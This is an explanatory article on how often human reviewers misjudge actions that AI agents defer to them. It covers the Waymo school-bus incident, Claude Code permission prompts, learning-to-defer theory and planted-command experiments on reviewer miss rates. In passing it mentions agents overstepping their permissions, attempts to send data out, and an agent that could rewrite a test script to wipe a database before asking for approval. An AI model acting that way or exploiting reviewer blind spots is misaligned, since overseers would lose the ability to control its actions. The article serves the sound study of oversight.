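# How accurately people judge the actions an AI agent defers to them

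## What a reviewer is asked to decide, and the two ways to be wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages, spending money or driving a vehicle. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act directly on their surroundings, and lists human oversight among ten principles for managing the risk. In one common form of oversight, the agent stops before a doubtful action and lets a person decide. How much protection this gives depends on how often the person is right about the actions the agent defers. This arrangement failed in a traffic incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

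At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

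These NTSB findings are preliminary and may change. The agency has not determined a probable cause and gives no reason for the assistant's answer. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the car's question, but the NTSB account gives only the order of events. One wrong answer also cannot explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. The road-safety regulator has since opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles to find out whether a software fix failed, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

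The car in this case is the agent. (Waymo's documents use "agent" for the human staff, so "assistant" is a clearer word for them.) The car's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps on the task, with what it saw and did at each. Here that includes the approach, the stop, the cars going past, the question, the answer and the move forward. Deferral means handing the decision on a proposed action to a person before the agent carries it out. The person who approves or refuses the action is the reviewer. Papers on learning to defer, the branch of machine learning that trains a system to choose between deciding a case itself and passing it on, call this person the expert.

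The Austin assistant was asked about the scene, not whether the car could pass the bus. But a car that has stopped for what may be a loading school bus has no reason to keep waiting if the signals are off, so "No" in effect approved going ahead. Other requests concern the action directly. Waymo described one in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission: when a blackout has put out the traffic lights at a junction, its cars may ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then wait for the reply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which covers seven self-driving companies, describes what assistants supply as "guidance, approvals, or clarifications". All of these can be treated in much the same way when counting errors, provided the answer settles whether the agent goes ahead.

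Waymo told Congress in a February 2026 letter that its car treats an assistant's answer as advice and can reject it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). An exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to a general pool and takes the next request from another vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, none of which they watch continuously. So the reviewer starts each case without context and has to work out what has been happening. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), they can see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and they can rewind.

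The deferred set is the actions that reach a reviewer, and it can differ greatly from the full set of actions the agent proposes. Waymo says in the letter that a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies. Only the answers to the remaining requests matter, and those are probably the harder cases. The deferred set also changes with outside conditions. Waymo reported that during a power cut one December, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume from about five in the afternoon. An assistant working that evening would have judged a different mix of scenes than the week before, even with no change to the car's software or its rule for requesting help.

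### The same arrangement in software

Coding agents defer more literally. Anthropic documents the prompt that its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a user before it runs a command. A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and a line stating that the command requires approval. The user can answer yes, no, or yes with an instruction not to ask again about commands of that kind. The last answer saves a rule for future sessions in the same project, so the agent stops deferring those commands and no person judges them.

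Other actions are never deferred to the user. Claude Code has a list of commands that only read files, which it runs without asking, with some exceptions. Users can also write rules that allow actions, block them or force a prompt. The session's mode matters even more. In Manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network. In Auto mode, the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user, who sees few routine prompts, though rules that require a prompt still produce one. Two people can therefore give the same agent the same task and be asked to review quite different sets of actions, so an error rate measured on one set may be a poor guide to the other.

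A third case is a browser agent that shops or books travel. It might choose train tickets, then stop at the checkout page and show the user the seller, the amount and a button to confirm. The user should confirm if the tickets are the ones they wanted, and refuse if the agent has picked the wrong date or is on a fraudulent copy of the railway's site. The seller's name and the amount may look the same in each case.

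Whether a reviewer should refuse an action depends on what the action would do, and the prompt may show very little of that. `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "test". If the agent rewrote that script ten steps earlier so that it wipes a database, the user sees the same command but should refuse it. In Austin the standard was clear, because Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, but for software the right answer often depends on what the user wanted, and careful people can disagree about it. Anyone who reports a reviewer's error rate should explain how they decided such cases.

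### Four outcomes and three rates

When there is a right answer, a review can end in four ways. The reviewer can approve or refuse a good action, or approve or refuse a bad one. The counts below are invented and show these outcomes for a reviewer who has judged 500 deferred actions.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action should be refused | 30 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 40 |
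| Action is acceptable | 46 (false alarms) | 414 (rightly approved) | 460 |
| Total | 76 | 424 | 500 |

The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the reviewer approves, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The catch rate is one minus the miss rate, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses, here 46 of 460, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are unacceptable, here 40 of 500, or 8%. It depends on the actions sent for review, not on the reviewer.

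The Austin answer was a miss. A false alarm would have been a "Yes" about a bus parked with its signals off, which would have kept the car waiting unnecessarily.

Most mistakes with these figures come from dividing by the wrong total. Ten of the 424 approved actions, or 2.4%, were bad. That percentage is low mainly because few of the actions submitted for review were bad, and it could be this low even if the reviewer approved a quarter of the bad ones.

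Overall accuracy hides the same thing. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = 1 − b·m − (1 − b)·f

which for the table gives 1 − 0.02 − 0.092, or 88.8%. A reviewer who approved all 500 actions without reading them would be right 460 times, or 92%. By accuracy alone the second reviewer is the better one, and they would catch nothing. The formula also shows accuracy moving while the reviewer stays the same: with the same miss and false-alarm rates, on a set where half the actions are bad, it falls to 82.5%. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey's office names correctness and handling time as its measures of an assistant's performance. Correctness expressed as a single percentage would have exactly this weakness, and so does a high approval rate on a coding agent's prompts, which a careful reviewer of good actions and a careless reviewer of any actions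 will both produce.

The Austin case is a single miss, so it doesn't give us a rate of any kind either. To calculate a miss rate, we would need to know how many other times assistants received a car's question about a bus whose signals were on, and how often they correctly said the signals were on. Those figures are not public. All seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey's office even how often their assistants step in.

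### Sensitivity and criterion

One reviewer may miss more bad actions than another because they are worse at telling bad actions from good ones, or because they are more reluctant to refuse. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick a signal out of noise, calls the ability to tell the two apart "sensitivity" and the tendency to approve or refuse "response bias".

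We can think of each action as raising some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad actions raise more suspicion on average, but some look innocent, and some good actions look odd. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer's suspicion separates bad actions from good ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before refusing an action.

Suppose the reviewer in the table starts refusing on weaker grounds. Textbooks usually assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for actions that should be approved and one for actions that should be refused. On that assumption, cutting the misses from 10 to 4 would raise the false alarms from 46 to 115. The reviewer would be no better at telling the two kinds of action apart. Only a gain in sensitivity, for instance from a clearer view of what the agent has done, can reduce both errors.

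Telling a poor reviewer to be more careful mostly shifts the criterion, but a manager who counts only misses will think it has worked. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. For example, a reviewer with no sensitivity who refuses 30% of all actions will catch 30% of the bad ones by luck, with a false-alarm rate of 30%.

### Why accuracy on deferred actions can differ

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey's office, the company certifies its assistants for each type of request before they handle live ones, and their training includes simulations that replay recorded events. A score on that kind of test gives some indication of how well a person judges such scenes in general. A deferral rule depends more narrowly on how well the person judges the actions the agent actually hands over, at the moment it hands them over. Four conditions can make these two levels of accuracy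 differ.

One reason a reviewer may misjudge an action is missing context. The agent has been through the whole trajectory, but the reviewer may see only a single command or a few seconds of video, and the fact that makes the action wrong may lie outside that excerpt. A test that gives reviewers the complete record and plenty of time measures an ability they may have no chance to use at work.

An agent that defers when it is unsure keeps the easy decisions and passes on the blurred, unusual and ambiguous cases. If people also find these cases difficult, a reviewer who is right 99 times in 100 on ordinary scenes could do much worse on them, though the loss of accuracy could be small if different things are difficult for people and the agent.

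The base rate of bad actions affects what a reviewer expects. When nearly every deferred action is acceptable, the reviewer gets little practice with bad ones and has good reason to expect the next action to be fine. A test in which half the actions are bad creates a different expectation, and perhaps a different criterion for rejecting an action.

Finally, review load is the number of deferred actions the reviewer has already judged in the session. Frequent prompts can lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". A reviewer's miss rate may therefore differ between the fifth prompt of the morning and the two-hundredth.

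## The error rates a deferral rule needs

An agent's doubt about an action is a poor reason to defer it if the reviewer is more likely than the agent to misjudge it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, illustrates this with a medical example. A model that detects melanoma is bad at recognising the unpigmented kind, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

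Older methods, known as rejection learning, gave the model a fixed penalty for every case it declined to decide. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the loss from the person's answer, so the model is penalized more for deferring cases the person tends to get wrong. They treated the person as "a fixed, unknown black-box" who may hold information the model lacks. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so they tested the method on partly synthetic data.

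### The loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the problem in the form that much later work starts from. Let x be what the system observes about a case, y the right answer, h(x) the system's own answer and e the expert's answer. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it decides alone. When all mistakes cost the same, the system should minimise

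L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x))·1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x)·1{e ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases and the expert's answers to them. The loss is joint because it counts the errors of whoever makes the final decision.

The choice of r(x) at one x does not affect any other x, so the minimum comes from a separate comparison for each kind of case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a fixed cost c for consulting the second decider. The best rule is then to defer when

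P(e ≠ y | x) + c < P(h(x) ≠ y | x)

or in words, when the expert's chance of error on this case, plus the cost of asking, is below the system's own. The cost is in units of mistakes. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of being wrong about an action and the reviewer 12%. If a review costs as much as a twentieth of a mistake, deferring comes to 0.17 against 0.20 and is worth it. At a tenth of a mistake it comes to 0.22 and is not.

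This rule uses only the reviewer's error rate on cases that look like this one to the system, P(e ≠ y | x), not their average accuracy.

### How the expert's recorded answers enter the training

Nobody knows P(e ≠ y | x) in advance, so the system has to learn it from records that contain the case, the right answer and what the expert answered. Mozannar and Sontag use a neural network with one score for each possible answer and an extra score for deferral. The network takes whichever option scores highest. A standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. If S_y is the share of the right answer and S_defer the share of deferral, the training loss on one record is

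−log S_y(x) − 1{e = y}·log S_defer(x)

The first term raises the share of the right answer on every record. The second raises the share of deferral, but only on records where the expert was right. Where the expert was wrong, only the first term applies, so the record trains the network to answer rather than defer.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that a network flexible enough to minimise it fully would follow the best rule. If the expert is right with probability a on cases like x, that network gives deferral a share of a/(1 + a) and gives each answer a share equal to its own probability divided by (1 + a). For an action that is acceptable with probability 0.7, if a = 0.8, the shares are 0.39 for "acceptable", 0.17 for "refuse" and 0.44 for deferral, so the network defers. If a = 0.6, they are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so it decides alone.

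Expert answers are usually the scarce part of the data. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, call it unrealistic to expect one person to answer every training case. They compare training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly with a staged method, which first trains the classifier on plentiful cases without expert answers, then learns when to defer from the few that have them. Staged training can do worse because the classifier never learns to concentrate on the cases the person tends to get wrong. Their bounds on this loss shrink as the classifier becomes more complex relative to the deferral rule. This is mildly encouraging for anyone adding a deferral rule to an existing large agent, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviewer answers needed to estimate the reviewer's errors.

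### What the theory assumes about those answers

None of this requires a constant error rate. A reviewer can be excellent on payments and hopeless on database changes, provided the records show it. The theory does need the following:

- The records come from the cases of interest. Mozannar and Sontag assume independent draws of x and y from the distribution the system will face, with the expert's answer drawn from that expert's usual answers to such a case. Records of routine commands say little about unusual ones.
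- The expert has the same information in the records as in use. They may see more than the system does, and nothing in the algebra prevents them from seeing less.
- Deferral itself leaves the answer unchanged. The person would answer in the same way whether the case came from a test set or from an agent that had stopped to ask.
- Earlier cases have no effect on the present answer, given the same x.
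- Someone can establish the right answer for each training record.

Deferral rules send reviewers an unrepresentative selection of cases. This doesn't bias the estimated error rate if the rule selects only by x, because the estimate is conditional on x. The rule can then use the estimate wherever the records cover that part of the range. Selection by something outside x can bias the estimate. For example, a Waymo car may resolve a request for help before an assistant replies, and this can't be predicted with certainty when the request is sent. An error rate estimated from all requests could be too low for the ones that stay unresolved.

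Whose answers to record depends on who will receive the requests. Madras and colleagues suggest sampling from many people, on the grounds that decision-makers share common tendencies, whereas Charusaie and colleagues want to capture the strengths and weaknesses of the particular expert. If a car's request goes to whichever assistant is free, the deferral rule needs the average error rate for the people on duty. For a coding agent with a single user, it needs that user's error rate, which could be far from the average for all users.

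Experiments have contradicted the assumption that deferral leaves people's answers unchanged. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used wildlife conservation data to test different ways of telling people that the AI had deferred. The message significantly affected their accuracy, and they did much better when they were told of the deferral but not shown the AI's prediction. An error rate measured without that message would therefore have been too high for a system that used it. Deferral can also affect the two kinds of error differently. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a model that could withhold its prediction where it was mostly wrong. Withholding reduced the harm from over-reliance on the model overall but increased false negatives, the medical counterpart of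 misses.

### When the agent's confidence is enough

Many systems don't estimate the reviewer's error and defer whenever their own confidence drops below a cut-off. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this rule in cascades, in which one model passes difficult inputs to another that uses more compute, but the same algebra applies when the second decider is a person. They showed that a confidence cut-off achieves the same trade-off between errors and deferrals as the best rule if two rankings of the cases agree: one by the first decider's chance of being right, and the other by how far that chance exceeds the second decider's.

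A constant error rate for the second decider guarantees this agreement, because subtracting the same number from every case doesn't change their order. A constant rate isn't necessary, though, because the order may also stay the same when the reviewer does slightly worse on the cases the agent finds hard.

The orders differ when the reviewer is a specialist. Imagine an agent that is wrong on 30% of its changes to an encryption library and 15% of its train bookings. Its user misjudges 40% of the encryption changes but only 2% of the bookings, because they know which day they want to travel. A confidence cut-off sends the encryption changes to the user first, which makes the outcome worse. If asking is only a small burden, the best rule would defer the bookings and leave the encryption changes with the agent.

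Jitkrittum and colleagues describe two more failures. If the right answer to a case is close to random, confidence will be low but the second decider will do no better, so deferring the case wastes the review. An instruction so vague that careful reviewers would disagree about what the user meant may be such a case. Confidence can also be misleading when the inputs differ from those in training.

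A deferral rule needs the reviewer's error rate even when that rate is constant, because the ranking does not determine the cut-off. With a cost of 0.05 per review, an agent should defer above a 15% chance of error if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and above 45% if the reviewer is wrong 40% of the time.

### Which assumptions the theory of 2025 and 2026 relaxes

Some recent work improves the guarantees but still models the experts as predefined functions that do not change. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), for example, prove consistency results for choosing among several experts, with costs that can depend on the case and the right answer.

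Changes in a person's accuracy over time have had more attention. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models accuracy as depending on how many cases the person has already received. Each deferral then changes the person's error rate on later cases, so comparing the person and the system one case at a time no longer gives the best rule. The system might do better to decide a moderately hard case itself so that the person is fresh for a harder one. The study used simulated experts, with fatigue curves whose shape came from psychology.

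Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, keep the comparison but let the expert's error rate change over time. Their system infers the current rate from whether the expert was right on recently deferred cases, since it has no expert answers for the others. The experts in their tests are simulated too, though some follow the accuracy curves of real image annotators. Training still requires a record, for every step, of whether the expert was right.

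A third approach learns during use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the available experts and their reliability to change over time, and the system learns only whether the option it chose was correct. Under assumptions that include linear scoring, the paper bounds the regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. The bound grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, so halving the bound on average regret per round takes about eight times as many rounds. The method also has to choose at random some of the time. For an agent with access to a live database, that could mean occasionally running a command that its rule would have sent to a person, which few operators would accept. The method also depends on feedback about whether its choices were correct, but an operator may never find out that an approved action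 was harmful.

A deferral rule can also choose what information the reviewer gets. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that chooses both an expert and what extra material to give them, weighing the expected reduction in error against the price of the material. An expert who is worse without the material may be the better choice with it. But the training procedure runs each expert on the same record with different material. This is simple when the experts are models, but a person would remember the case from last time.

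So the theory no longer has to assume fixed reliability or fixed information, but it then needs more data or stronger assumptions elsewhere. Less work has addressed the effect of the deferral message. In these models, deferral changes a person's answers only through workload, if at all. Researchers could treat the message as another piece of material in Montreuil and colleagues' framework, but they would still have to record how people answer with and without it.

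### Allow, block or defer

The loss above counts all mistakes equally, but an agent's mistakes are rarely equally serious. Blocking a harmless test run wastes a few minutes, while allowing a command that wipes a database may set work back by weeks. An agent can also refuse an action without asking a reviewer, which avoids that kind of damage. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss allows any set of penalties, and the rule for actions follows from it.

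Let p be the chance, given everything the agent knows, that an action is harmful and should be refused. Let H be the cost of the harm, B the cost of blocking a good action and c the cost of a review, including the delay. The reviewer has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. The expected costs of the agent's options are

allow: pH

block: (1 − p)B

defer: c + pmH + (1 − p)fB

Deferring always incurs the cost of the review. It incurs the harm if the action is bad and the reviewer misses it, and the cost of blocking if the action is good and the reviewer refuses it. Setting the cost of deferring below the cost of allowing and collecting the terms in p gives

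p > (fB + c) / ((1 − m)H + fB)

and setting it below the cost of blocking gives

p < (B(1 − f) − c) / (mH + B(1 − f))

The agent should go ahead below the lower of these limits, defer between them, and refuse without asking above the upper one.

Doctors have used the same pair of limits for decades to decide when to order a test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, credit them to Pauker and Kassirer (1980). In the medical version, disease corresponds to harm, treatment to blocking, and the test to the reviewer. Without a test, a doctor treats patients whose probability of disease is above a single threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test splits this threshold in two, and the doctor tests only patients whose probability falls between them.

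The corresponding single threshold for an agent with no reviewer is p = B/(H + B), where allowing and blocking cost the same. A review is worth most at exactly this point. Translated from Böttcher and Felder's formula, the saving there is

(1 − m − f)·HB/(H + B) − c

If this is negative, deferral is not worthwhile at any p. The factor 1 − m − f is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is zero for a reviewer with no sensitivity, so deferring to that reviewer has no benefit, however little effort the reviews take.

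### The rule with numbers

Suppose that H = 100, B = 5, c = 0.2 and f = 0.03. With a miss rate of 10%, the lower limit is 0.35/90.15, or about 0.4%, and the upper limit is 4.65/14.85, or about 31%. With a miss rate of 86.4%, which researchers have measured in practice (the next section describes how), the limits are 0.35/13.75 and 4.65/91.25, so deferral is best only from about 2.5% to 5.1%. Expected costs at four levels of risk show how the higher miss rate affects individual actions.

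| Chance of harm p | Allow | Block | Defer, m = 0.10 | Defer, m = 0.864 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 4.95 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| 4% | 4.00 | 4.80 | 0.74 | 3.80 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 4.50 | 1.34 | 8.98 |
| 40% | 40.00 | 3.00 | 4.29 | 34.85 |

At a 1% chance of harm, asking the better reviewer cuts the expected loss by more than half, while asking the worse one leads to a higher expected loss than letting the action through. The 10% row matters more for safety. An agent set up for the better reviewer would defer an action with a 10% chance of harm. If the actual reviewer misses 86.4% of bad actions, deferring lets most of the harm through, even though it looks cautious, and the expected loss is twice that of blocking the action.

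Deferral saves the most when the chance of harm is 4.8%, where it saves 3.94 per action with the better reviewer and 0.30 with the worse one. With these costs, deferral saves nothing, whatever the chance of harm, once the miss rate passes about 93%.

Someone who does not know the miss rate, m, can solve the inequalities for it. At p = 1%, deferring beats allowing if the reviewer misses fewer than about 65% of harmful actions. At p = 10%, deferring beats blocking if the reviewer misses fewer than about 42%. A rough measurement of the miss rate may be enough to choose at one level of risk but not at another.

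A single accuracy figure cannot replace the two rates. The reviewer with 500 invented decisions in the previous section had a miss rate of 25%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and an overall error rate of 11.2%. With the costs used here, the two rates put the upper limit for deferral at a 14.6% chance of harm. Using 11.2% for both rates would raise that limit to 27%. For an action with a 20% chance of harm, deferral would then appear to cost 2.9, compared with 4.0 for blocking, but its actual cost is 5.6.

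### Simpler rules in recent work on agents

Recent papers on agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind coding assistants, often use a special case of this rule. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) defines the right answer as whatever the human prefers, so the human's review takes time but cannot be wrong. The agent should then defer when its chance of error exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of a mistake. With the figures above, this threshold is 0.2/100, or 0.2%. An agent using it would send the worse reviewer every action with a chance of error between 0.2% and 2.5%, and each of those reviews would cost more than it saved. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to follow the rule almost perfectly, which suggests that a model could follow a rule with a wrong number in it just as closely.

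*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) assumes that the senior decider is right with a constant probability q. At its last step, the agent should escalate if its belief that it is right falls below q minus the cost of escalating, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. This rule is the best one when the error rate is constant, and it has the limits that Jitkrittum and colleagues identified. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) is closer to real actions because it includes unequal costs and a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. But its guard can only allow or escalate an action, not block it, so the riskiest actions always go to the reviewer, including those above the upper limit.

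All these rules also depend on the agent's estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared models' implied estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy in 304 combinations of model and condition, and the models were overconfident in 201. An overconfident agent underestimates p, so it allows actions it should have deferred or blocked.

The miss and false-alarm rates may vary with p. Actions near the lower limit may be bad in ways that are hard to see, and a reviewer who catches most blatantly bad actions could still miss nearly all of these. Setting the lower limit requires the reviewer's rates on actions close to it, because rates averaged over all deferred actions could put the limit in the wrong place.

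## Measuring a reviewer with actions whose right answer is known

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a model would take over most of these decisions by default. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But if nearly all the commands are safe, careful reviewers would also approve nearly all of them.

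With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

approval rate = b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f)

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 deferred actions should be refused. A reviewer who misses one bad action in ten and refuses 2.6% of the good ones approves 97% of the total. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random, without reading anything, also approves 97% but misses 97% of the bad actions. An approval rate limits the possible miss rate only when bad actions are common. If 10% of deferred actions were bad, people who refuse 3% could catch at most 30% of the bad ones. If fewer than 3% were bad, a 97% approval rate would be compatible with any miss rate from zero to 100%. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the share of deferred actions that were bad.

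The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the two percentages may describe different people judging different commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Surveys suggest that people review some permission requests carefully and approve others with little or no review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests: 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim, and 20.6% that they approve by default. Most (76.6%) check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, so the same person may read one request carefully and approve the next with little review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues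 (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, so a manager can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reviews permission requests carefully.

These answers are self-reports of habits. They are weak evidence of how often reviewers err, since a developer who approves every web request unread may be right every time. To find the miss rate, an assessor has to show reviewers some actions known to be bad.

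### Choosing a standard of correctness

Calling an action "known to be bad" requires a standard, and reasonable standards give different answers. For example, a travel assistant might add $12 of insurance to a booking without being told to. An assessor who judges by authorisation will call this wrong because the user never requested it. One who judges by the user's wishes has to ask the user, who may be pleased. One who judges by harm will conclude that the purchase hardly matters.

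Anthropic built its classifier around authorisation. The instructions treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a batch deletion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but had mistaken something the user said earlier for consent. When Anthropic later graded real sessions, it scored harm and explicit consent separately. The harm scale ran from a reversible change in the user's own workspace to irreversible damage across a company, and the consent scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. With separate scores, an assessor can count only actions that were both serious and unrequested.

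The assessor has to write down the chosen standard before any reviewer answers. Otherwise it's easy to decide afterwards that an action most people approved must have been acceptable, which lowers the miss rate by definition. It also helps to have two or more people label each action independently. The assessor can then report separately any action they label differently. Dropping those actions would leave only clear cases in the test, while the real queue still contains unclear ones.

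### Planting the actions and counting the errors

A planted action is one that an assessor places among the real ones, already knowing the right answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this as a routine check on reviewers and calls it "habituation testing". Reviewers receive proposals that contain a material error, and the system blocks these proposals even if the reviewer approves them. The paper argues that if approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than it is configured to be.

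The assessor also has to plant harmless actions, preferably ones that resemble the bad ones, because a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The 125 labelled actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* include 12 that look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting `node_modules`, a folder of packages that a developer can download again. A reviewer who refuses every delete command would catch the harmful deletions but would also wrongly refuse this one.

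*Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe one in a test set for automated guards. The two tasks have the same request and command but differ in the tool that the command runs. A human reviewer who saw only the request and the command could not tell them apart, so even a skilled reviewer's catch rate would equal their false-alarm rate, apart from chance. Such pairs are a good test of whether a prompt contains enough information, but to test the reviewer, the tasks must differ in something the reviewer can see.

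Refusals can also be right by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as reviewers, gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. The paper therefore also records whether the reviewer identified the actual fault in each correct refusal. An assessor could ask human reviewers for their reasons too, but this would slow the reviews.

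Asking reviewers how confident they are takes less work than planting actions whose right answer is known, but it can't replace it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 39% success rate isn't a catch rate for permission prompts, because participants were reviewing finished code and fixing a defect is harder than refusing an action, but the mismatch between confidence and success is still a reason to be wary of using confidence to measure accuracy.

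In that experiment, the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a test built on one or two items could have given a figure almost anywhere in that range. Participants fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. Practice could explain some of that improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group that went without results. Telling reviewers which actions were planted may still change the error rate an assessor is trying to measure.

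The last step is an interval. For k catches in n planted bad actions, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, Wilson's 95% interval runs between the two values of

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The invented reviewer who caught 30 of 40 bad actions has a miss rate of 25%, with an interval from 14% to 40%. With the costs used earlier and this reviewer's false-alarm rate of 10%, deferring an action with a 10% chance of harm is better than blocking it only if the miss rate is below 38.5%. The interval extends slightly above that threshold, so 40 planted actions don't quite settle the choice. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take nearly 300 planted actions.

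Few users would tolerate 300 fake dangers, so assessors usually have to pool results from many people. The pooled average is usable for a staff of interchangeable reviewers but is a poor measure of any one of them.

### One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions

With its August announcement, Anthropic published the largest experiment of this kind on a coding agent. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

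The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval from 11.6% to 15.8%. They missed the other 86.4%, the figure used for the worse reviewer in the earlier cost calculations. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

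| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Using people as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The narrow interval around 13.6% reflects the number of testers. It doesn't cover the choice of commands, because Anthropic doesn't list them or say how many different ones the vendor used. If there were only ten, the result depends heavily on those ten, for people and classifier alike. The classifier's miss rate also varied with the items in Anthropic's earlier tests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With only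 52 cases, the true rate for the real actions could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested the system on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits never reached the classifier.

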